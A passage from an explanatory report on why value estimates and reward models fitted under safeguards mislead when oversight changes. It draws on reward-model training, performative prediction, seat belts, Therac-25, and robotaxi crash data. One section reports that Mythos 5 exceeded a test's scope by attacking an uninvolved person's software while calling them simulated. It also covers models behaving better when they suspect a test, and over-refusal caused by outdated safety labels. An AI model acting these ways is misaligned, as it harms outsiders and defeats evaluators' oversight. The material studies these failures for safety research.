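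If a scorer judged only whether a half-finished patch already contained a mistake, the correct score would not depend on who reviewed the patch. But the scorer's training labels would have to come from inspecting the patch rather than from the eventual outcome.

### Training against a judge

Training a language model against a reward model changes the policy at every update, so each training run also tests the reward model under policy shift. Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on a text game of household tasks, refitting the reward model to the agent's latest policy before each of three rounds. The agent's success rate rose from 65% to 88%. Within a round, though, the agent could change enough to make the reward model inaccurate. With a reward model fitted to 10,000 runs, the success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70% while the scores kept rising. Choudhury also trained several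 reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but the scores all rose together.

Starting with a more accurate reward model doesn't reliably help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that act as judges and give their verdicts as text. Some judges reasoned before choosing between two short stories, and others answered immediately. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the models trained with them had 0.6 to 8 billion. The researchers used a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, fitted to votes on Reddit stories, to measure both the judges' accuracy and the quality of the finished models.

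On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size than the judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. With each writer taken at its best point, the writers they trained led by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. In a separate test of one judge saved at different stages of its training, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later one with 82.3%.

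The reference judge is a weak point in this study because it also answers immediately and comes from the same family of models, so it may favour writers trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues used a different and much larger judge, it preferred the stories from the immediate-answer side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better writer opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The study shows that accuracy on a fixed set was a poor guide to which judge would do best by the reference judge's standard, but not how far any judge's accuracy fell on the new stories.

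Agnihotri and Kapoor did measure a judge on the changing answers, and their results are more encouraging. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that the final answer to a maths problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from four other language models and froze it. They then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, with 256 new answers at each step, and checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key that the judge had no access to.

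The judge's calibration error over the run was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from its next-word predictions. The first judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 points below the true success rate throughout, so the model in training didn't learn to exploit it. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key.

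The judge became overconfident when the problems got harder. In a run restricted to problems that the model mostly got wrong, the judge's average estimate was 0.28, but the true success rate was 0.17. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame their calibration data, which covered problems of mixed difficulty. A change in the mix of right and wrong answers can cause this overconfidence even if the judge treats each answer as before. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then correct 77% of the time if half of all answers are correct, but only 41% of the time if 17% are. The judge was also overconfident about code, where only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 were right.

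The experiment had one training run of each kind, with a small model and a much larger judge that the researchers' own company built. A more basic reason not to extend the result to value estimates is that the judge scores finished answers, which leave no further actions for any policy to take, so the policy gap is zero. The experiment tests whether the fitting error stays small as the answers change. A process reward model fitted to sampled continuations could pass the same test and still be wrong about what a new model, or a new reviewer, will do next.

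### When the labelling rules change

Even a reward model, which judges finished answers, becomes outdated if the definition of a good answer changes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at OpenAI, where people had labelled responses under safety guidelines that the company later revised, and fixing the labels was slow and expensive. In one experiment, a language model trained against a reward model that had learned from outdated safety data refused too many harmless requests.

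Their alternative keeps the rules separate from the labels. A language model estimates whether a response fits short descriptions, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to an ordinary reward for helpfulness. When the guidelines change, developers can edit the descriptions and refit the weights in a few minutes on a laptop. Adding this reward to the outdated reward model cut over-refusals by 10% and made the responses safer.

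The outdated guidelines may not have caused all the over-refusals. Mu and colleagues also collected human labels under their current guidelines, and the first model they trained on those labels refused every harmless request in the test. The annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals. Once the researchers added more under the same guidelines, refusals became much less frequent.

A cleaner way to measure the effect of new rules is to label the same items under both the old rules and the new ones. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how experts relabel a reference set of posts under a new content policy and track which labels change, before anyone alters the moderation systems. If 8 posts in 100 change label, a classifier that matched the old labels perfectly is now wrong about those 8. This 8% error corresponds to the regime gap without any fitting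 error.

Other developers give the model the rules as an input. *CoPE* (2025) trains a content classifier on contradictory policies that give the same post different labels, so the classifier can be accurate only by following the policy text. *BabelSafe* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier that reads the rules with each request. The classifier did equally well on its original rules and on rules added in a second stage of training, with an F1 score of 0.97 for simple requests in both cases. This shows that it hadn't forgotten the old rules, but because it had trained on both sets, the result doesn't show how it would handle rules written after training.

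None of these studies changes a content filter, a tool permission or the amount of human review while keeping the language model and its scorer fixed. The experiments with new policies are related evidence, but they may overstate how well a scorer would hold up under such a change. Training usually changes a policy in small steps, and Choudhury deliberately kept each new policy close to the last, whereas a company can remove a reviewer overnight. A new policy also tends to write different text, which can change the score. Removing the reviewer leaves the text of the half-finished patch unchanged, so the scorer still gives it 0.93.

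## What if people and models behave differently because the safeguard is there?

The patch example assumed that a language model writes the same code whether or not anyone reviews it. Recomputing a value by changing only the catch rate similarly assumes that everyone affected by the safeguard will behave the same way when it changes. If people adjust in the way Lucas described, the recomputed value can also be wrong.

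Suppose the delivery robot's operators know that the overseer has left, so they start checking the short route before each trip. Hazards fall from 20% of short trips to 10%, and the route is worth 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. The robot's stored estimate of 8.81 is too high, and an engineer who set the catch rate to zero and changed nothing else would get −10, which is too low. Losing the overseer alone would lower the value of a trip by 18.81, and the operators' checks restore 10 of that, or 53%.

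| What the operators do once the overseer has left | Hazards | Short route is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 20% | −10 |
| Take more care | 10% | 0 |
| Take enough care to make the two routes equal | 4% | 6 |
| Keep crashes as rare as they were | 1% | 9 |

In the last row the old estimate is nearly right again. The robot used to crash on 1% of short trips. If the operators keep crashes at that rate, the route is worth slightly more than before because nobody stops the robot any more.

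The engineer's mistake does no harm while the long route is open. If that route were closed and each undelivered parcel carried a penalty of 5, the engineer would keep the robot at the depot, even though sending it out would be better by 5 per trip.

### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Economists have studied this question most closely in drivers. In 1966 the US government issued its first car safety rules, which required seat belts and other equipment. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful and that drivers had responded by taking more risks.

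Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant couldn't find any benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, explains that the estimate came from trends in published death figures and their relation to economic and other variables. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside cars had offset 100% of the lives saved inside them.

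The method's weak point is that any error in the estimated death rate without the rules looks like a change in how people drive, and nobody can observe that rate. Robertson notes that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used figures over time and found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the equipment appeared to be much larger. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests of the idea have used national or state totals and found some offsetting.

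Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had better data. They knew how many people wore belts in each US state for most years from 1983 to 1997. They also separated deaths among car occupants from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, pedestrian deaths should rise with belt use.

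The comparison is difficult because people also buckle up in response to danger. In a simple regression, 10% more belt use went with about 1% more occupant deaths. Comparing each state only with itself over time changed the result to 0.5% fewer deaths. But a state might still promote belts because of a bad year on the roads, so Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that came from new laws, whose timing depended mostly on politics. The estimated effect grew to 1.3% fewer deaths.

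They found no significant effect on deaths outside cars, and a smaller dataset on the number of accidents gave the same result. The measured offset was therefore indistinguishable from zero. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, a 2023 study that linked the stricter type of law, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths.

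One result in Cohen and Einav's study could suggest that people drive less carefully when they wear seat belts. The government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav's estimate was 46% to 73% lower, at 1,500 to 3,000. The gap may exist because people who start wearing belts late differ from those who started early. Careless driving seems a less likely explanation because it should also have increased pedestrian deaths, which the study did not find. Still, the pedestrian test is not very sensitive. It misses carelessness that endangers only other people in cars, and a change is harder to detect among the roughly 5,000 deaths a year outside cars than among the 35,000 inside them.

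Racing drivers seem to behave as Peltzman expected. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, which is another full offset. But racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to use added safety to go faster, and commuters gain much less from doing so. At the depot, it therefore matters what the operators gain by being careless. If checking the route takes half an hour a day, they have a good reason to stop once somebody else is watching the robot.

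All these studies concern adding a safeguard, and the offset can be much larger when one is removed. Suppose the depot starts with no overseer and careful operators, so that hazards occur on 10% of short trips and the route is worth 0. Adding the 95% overseer would raise its value to 9.41 if the operators stayed careful. If they relax and hazards rise to 20%, the value reaches 8.81, which is only 6% less benefit. If the overseer is then removed and the operators become careful again, their care prevents 53% of the loss that would otherwise follow. As with the careless warehouse staff, a hazard matters more when nobody is there to catch it. For seat belts the difference should be only about twofold, because a belt prevents roughly half of the deaths that would occur without it, while the overseer prevents 95% of crashes. But a study of a strong safeguard's introduction could miss the offset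 even if removing the safeguard would produce a large one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

People can respond to a prediction as well as to a safeguard. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for this. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. In this framework, the distribution is D(θ), where θ is the deployed model's parameters, so deploying a different model changes the data. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which is closer to what people can react to.

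If ℓ(z, θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z, θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data from D(θ*), so retraining on those data gives the same model back.

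Suppose a screen at the depot shows the robot's forecast f of how often short trips meet a hazard, and staff clear the route more thoroughly when the forecast is high. With the overseer present, the actual hazard rate is 0.30 − 0.5f. Each week an engineer replaces the forecast with the rate just observed. Starting from a forecast of zero, the observed rates are 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and they approach 20%. A forecast of 20% is stable because it leads to hazards on 20% of trips.

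The stable forecast isn't optimal, though. If the loss is the squared error on each trip, counting a hazard as 1 and a clear run as 0, the best forecast is 27.5%. Staff respond to this higher forecast by clearing more pallets, so hazards fall to about 16%, and rarer hazards are easier to predict. The average loss is 0.149, compared with 0.160 for the stable forecast. The gap is small here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for minimising performative risk directly.

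Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and a small change in the model produces a sufficiently small change in the data. Each round of retraining then shrinks the remaining distance to the stable model by at least a fixed factor. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

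In the depot example, the third condition means that a one-point change in the forecast must move the hazard rate by less than one point. If staff reacted more strongly, so that the rate was 0.44 − 1.2f, then 20% would still be stable, but nobody would reach it by retraining. Starting from a forecast of 19%, retraining would lead to successive rates of 21.2%, 18.6% and 21.7%, each further from 20% than the last.

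*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining can converge in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. Here, averaging the last two weeks would make the swings die out. But after a safeguard changes, the older data describe the wrong regime.

None of this carries over from one oversight regime to another, because D depends on the regime as well as on the model. Suppose the overseer leaves and staff become more careful at every forecast f, so that the hazard rate is 0.15 − 0.5f. The stable forecast is now 10%. In the first week the screen still shows 20%, and hazards occur on only 5% of trips, because staff are reacting both to the overseer's absence and to an outdated forecast. With repeated retraining, the hazard rate then goes to 12.5%, 8.75% and so on towards 10%.

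Before the overseer left, the forecast of 20% matched the observed rate week after week. The model had accounted for how people respond with an overseer in the building, but an engineer could reasonably have taken the match as evidence that it had accounted for how people respond in general. The old data does not contain the 0.15 in the new formula.

### Do language models act differently in a test?

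Developers usually test a language model before they release it, and testing is also a form of oversight. If the model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test may poorly predict its behaviour after release.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2%. If the harm carries a penalty of 100 each time, a value estimate fitted to the tests will be too high by 8 for real use. An older model with the same tendencies that recognises only 2% of tests will show a rate of 9.8%. The newer model looks five times safer, yet the two act identically whenever they suspect nothing. (These figures are invented.)

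The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, encountered a version of this problem in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards against misuse off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack the software of a maintainer unconnected to the test, while describing that person as simulated.

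In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. They restarted the task just before the attack, from a summary of the model's earlier work, and simulated every response from the outside world. They added clarifications to the summary stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Separately, they asked the model directly about the situation.

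The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its attack rate. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced that to 3 of 25.

This experiment is the best evidence here against the simple behavioural account that the model behaves badly only because it believes the situation isn't real. The researchers controlled what the model had read, so a difference in scenarios can't explain the result. But the replays began when the model was already well into its plan, and it might have responded differently to the same facts at the outset. The experiment also varied whether the victim was real rather than whether anyone was monitoring the model, which is closer to what changes when an overseer leaves.

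Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target, and counted how often a model tried to attack an outsider instead. The last column gives the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
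| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are fake and expects no real harm, so the test could overstate the danger. This is a particular worry for GPT-6 Astra. The test understates the danger if a model holds back because it thinks somebody is testing its conduct.

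The second kind complicates the apparent progress among Anthropic's models. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, the model identified the purpose in 45%. The later Anthropic models attacked far less and showed much more of this awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition. The models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that recognition stopped the attacks. However, the researchers' reading of individual transcripts suggests that models that suspect such a test generally don't attack.

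The two zeros at the bottom of the table deserve different amounts of trust. When Opus 5.5 held back, its stated reason was usually that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but it may have known that it was being watched. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Its zero may therefore depend on the obstacles, in the way that the robot's clean record under a perfect overseer depends on the overseer, and could rise if somebody removed them. This is the mechanical channel again. (Opus 4.8's figure is doubtful for a duller reason: most of its runs hit a length limit before they finished.)

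All of this relies on what models write while they work and how they answer questions, which may not match what drives their actions. Mythos 5 is a good reason for caution. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task. If so, "this is only a test" may sometimes be an excuse the model produces after settling on a plan, and removing the excuse would not change the plan. That would fit the 25 attacks out of 25.

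Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real use as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic described incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic from real use showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Bad behaviour that testers dismiss because the model believed the situation wasn't real could therefore still occur in ordinary work.

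## What do cases from medicine, machinery and driving show?

Hospitals, machine makers and car companies also judge systems by records gathered under safeguards, usually without reinforcement learning. They mostly estimate the chance of harm, which is a simple kind of value estimate. If death has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, a patient with a 10% chance of dying under the hospital's usual care has a state value of −0.1.

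### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 in the US and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. Its designers had added the computer to a machine that could already run without one, and they kept the standard protections. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer, relied mainly on software for safety, and left out some of the hardware protections. It also reused program routines from the Therac-20.

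The reused software contained a timing fault. Operators typed "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators often typed "x" by mistake and then moved the cursor back to correct it. One part of the program set the beam for the chosen mode, and another positioned a turntable that held the equipment for each mode. Once the program had registered that data entry was complete, it spent about eight seconds setting magnets. If the operator corrected the mode during that time, the turntable moved but the beam settings could stay the same. A fast typist could therefore leave the beam set for X-rays and the turntable positioned for electrons, and the program never checked that the two matched.

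A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before it had an accident. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator quickly corrected an "x" to an "e" and started the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading far below the prescribed amount. Pauses were frequent and had never been more than a nuisance, so the operator resumed treatment, and the patient felt a second shock. He had been prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident. A second patient at the centre died in May, three weeks after a similar overdose.

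The same fault had also affected a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, where students learned radiation therapy. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week, then the problem disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that students were triggering the fault by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so no patient was at risk.

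Anyone counting injuries on the Therac-20 would have concluded that the fault was harmless. The blown fuses were better evidence of the danger, like the 190 stops in the delivery robot's log, but nobody connected them with overdoses until patients had died on the Therac-25.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out any programming errors remaining in the software, on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, with no justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified a switch and told users that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as a reason they hadn't suspected an overdose when a patient developed burns.

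Treating 500 patients without an accident rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 0.6% per patient. The Therac-25's early record was therefore weak evidence of safety, even though the machine had no interlocks to hide the fault. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

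It is unclear how much the Therac-20's clean record contributed to AECL's confidence. Leveson and Turner couldn't obtain details of how AECL developed the software, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 used Therac-20 routines. The evidence of a shared fault also applies only to the Tyler deaths. Regulators attributed the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, to a different software defect.

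AECL recalled the Therac-25 machines in 1987 and added hardware protections, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nobody can judge whether software is safe from the software alone, because flaws that killed people with the Therac-25 were harmless with the Therac-20.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

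In the 1990s, researchers in the US tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) compared several methods. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a method that produced readable rules gave the odd result that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

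In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why a model rated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that followed the model's predictions would have sent them home, withdrawing the care that had made them low-risk. The researchers decided not to use neural networks on patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, they couldn't tell what similar errors the networks had learned.

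Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate score for each of 46 facts about a patient, plus scores for some pairs of facts. It learned the same asthma pattern. The asthma graph shows scores in log-odds, and its axis goes no lower than −0.4. A score of −0.4 would reduce a patient's risk from 10.9% to about 7.5%, so the learned effect was probably no larger than that.

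How wrong the model would be about sending asthmatics home depends on how many would die without intensive care, which we can't work out from the size of the learned effect. If 7.5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% would die at home, a prediction of 7.5% is correct for intensive care but 17.5 points too low for home. The intensive-care records would be the same if 40% would die at home.

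As with the delivery robot, more data from the same hospitals would only confirm the pattern. Caruana (2022) points out that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors on the project used their judgment to explain the pattern, saying that most of these patients had probably gone straight to hospital. Caruana and colleagues found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and suspect that those patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. If asthmatics also see a doctor sooner because they pay attention to their breathing, that part of their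 advantage might remain even if they were treated at home.

Deleting the asthma score from the model is easy, but asthmatics then get the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma. That prediction is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A higher score would have to come from medical judgment or other data.

### Accurate models that harm patients

If a hospital had sent asthmatics home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and somebody might have noticed the error. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) describes a less visible problem, in which doctors use a model in a way that harms patients but the model still distinguishes well between those who survive and those who die.

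Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain cancer. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive for a year. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% survive. A model fitted to these records predicts 40% and 70%. Doctors decide that 40% is too low to justify the side effects and stop giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. But the treatment had been helping those patients, and without it only 20% survive. (These figures are invented.)

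| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before doctors used the model | Survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The additional deaths are all among patients with a poor prognosis, so the model seems to have become better at telling survivors from patients who died.

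Comparing predicted with actual survival would show that something had changed, because the model still predicts 40% for a group in which 20% survive. But the prediction would also have been wrong if doctors had responded to the poor prognosis by treating those patients more effectively and survival had risen above 40%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that stays well calibrated after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for the doctors' decisions. Knowing whether survival rose or fell is more informative than knowing only that the prediction was wrong, although survival can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as sicker patients arriving.

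### Cars with and without a person at the wheel

To measure the effect of removing a self-driving car's safety driver, researchers would want crash rates for the same software on the same roads, with and without the driver. The public data don't allow this comparison.

US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated cars. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police. Of these, 89 involved cars from Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the study.

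| Record | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, person supervising | 25 | Not published | Unknown |
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
| Human drivers in the same areas | 900,509 | 222 billion | 4.06 |

Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Its supervised cars had 25 crashes, but their crash rate is unknown because Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. Their rate would equal the driverless rate if they drove about 20 million miles, but would be twice as high at 10 million miles and half as high at 40 million. The crash count therefore doesn't show whether supervision made the cars safer.

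Knowing the mileage wouldn't be enough either. Companies may use supervised cars to test new software or to start driving in new places, which could raise their crash rate. But supervisors also prevent some crashes, and a successful takeover produces no crash report. Teoh and colleagues did include crashes in which a supervisor took over at the last moment and failed to avoid the collision.

Supervisors don't always pay attention, so the quality of this safeguard varies. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the person at the wheel had been looking at a phone.

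The comparison with human drivers is stronger, but it has several limitations:

- **Roads.** Driverless Waymo cars didn't use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human figures. But 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. The mileage data don't show how much each group used such roads.
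- **Reporting.** According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Teoh and colleagues' judgments about which crashes to count reduce this difference, but they are subjective.
- **Exposure.** In 31 of the 64 driverless crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could have been hurt. This makes comparisons of injuries less fair than comparisons of crashes.

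The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco.

In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. If 841 crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

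That is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.49. In earlier studies, Waymo's researchers added estimates of unreported crashes to the human totals, which is one likely reason for the difference. The two analyses still found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, at 82% and 81%. This makes it more credible that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate.

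These results are direct evidence about driving without a person at the wheel, so we don't have to assume that a supervised record will carry over. But they combine different versions of the cars. Waymo had recorded 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total came from the following six months. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the older miles. He also pointed out that remote staff can still help when a car has trouble, so removing the person at the wheel removes only one of the safeguards.

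### Freeways and robotaxis without monitors

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of automated freeway driving. In May 2026 it paused them nationwide following incidents in construction zones, then gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5 three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It has continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

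Waymo says these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't appear in its crash statistics. A low average crash rate therefore doesn't contradict California's description of the freeway service as an "imminent hazard".

Sataua's account doesn't explain why earlier testing failed to prevent the problem. Specialists may have taken over before cars could enter closures, or the cars may have encountered too few closures of this kind. If specialists always take over early in the new tests, a drive without incident won't show that the car would have stopped by itself.

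Tesla has also removed the safety monitors who rode in its Austin robotaxis when the service launched in 2025. By August 2026 the fleet appeared to be driving unsupervised, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In September the company began carrying passengers there in a car with no steering wheel. Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, reports that regulators were evaluating the launch.

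Remote operators remain a safeguard for Tesla's robotaxis, but they can also be involved in crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla filing that classified one incident as a remote operator collision. IIHS notes that companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so no one can reliably calculate how removing the monitors changed Tesla's crash rate.

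Tesla has a much larger record from privately owned cars whose drivers supervise the software. Tesla says this software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Even if that figure is right, it describes the software and an attentive driver together, so Tesla couldn't assume the same result without a driver.

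Motorhead argues that the record is getting worse, citing 950 crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. But people also drove more miles with the software, and the share of those miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. City driving is more complicated, so the crash rate could rise even if the software stayed the same.

### Masked costs, missing states and changed behaviour

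| Case | Masked costs | Missing states | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | On the Therac-20, protective circuits blocked the beam when the fault occurred | A beam too strong for the dose monitors to measure correctly | Operators continued treatment after malfunctions that had always been harmless |
| Pneumonia | Intensive care prevented deaths among asthmatics | Possibly asthmatics treated at home | Asthmatics may seek care sooner |
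| Cancer example | Radiotherapy prevented deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours | Patients who didn't receive radiotherapy | Doctors changed treatment because of the prediction |
| Self-driving cars | Supervisors prevented an unknown number of crashes | Possibly some kinds of freeway closure | Supervisors can become inattentive |

The evidence that safeguards masked a fault's harm is strongest for the Therac-25, because investigators found the same fault on a machine with interlocks and on one without them. Missing information about the machine's state made the accidents worse. The dose monitors couldn't handle the intense beam and gave a low reading, so the display didn't warn the operator that the first patient at Tyler had received an overdose.

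An operator at another clinic also continued to rely on protection that the new machine didn't have. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the operator had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The studies of drivers raised a different concern, that people might take more risks after gaining a safeguard.

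## How can a value estimate be made to survive a change of safeguards?

The simplest way to keep a value estimate correct is to train with a safeguard and never remove it. AECL did something similar when it made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine safer by adding hardware protections like those it had left out. Every alternative to keeping the safeguard requires some evidence of what happens when it fails, and a better safeguard leaves less of this evidence because it fails less often.

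### Keeping the filter

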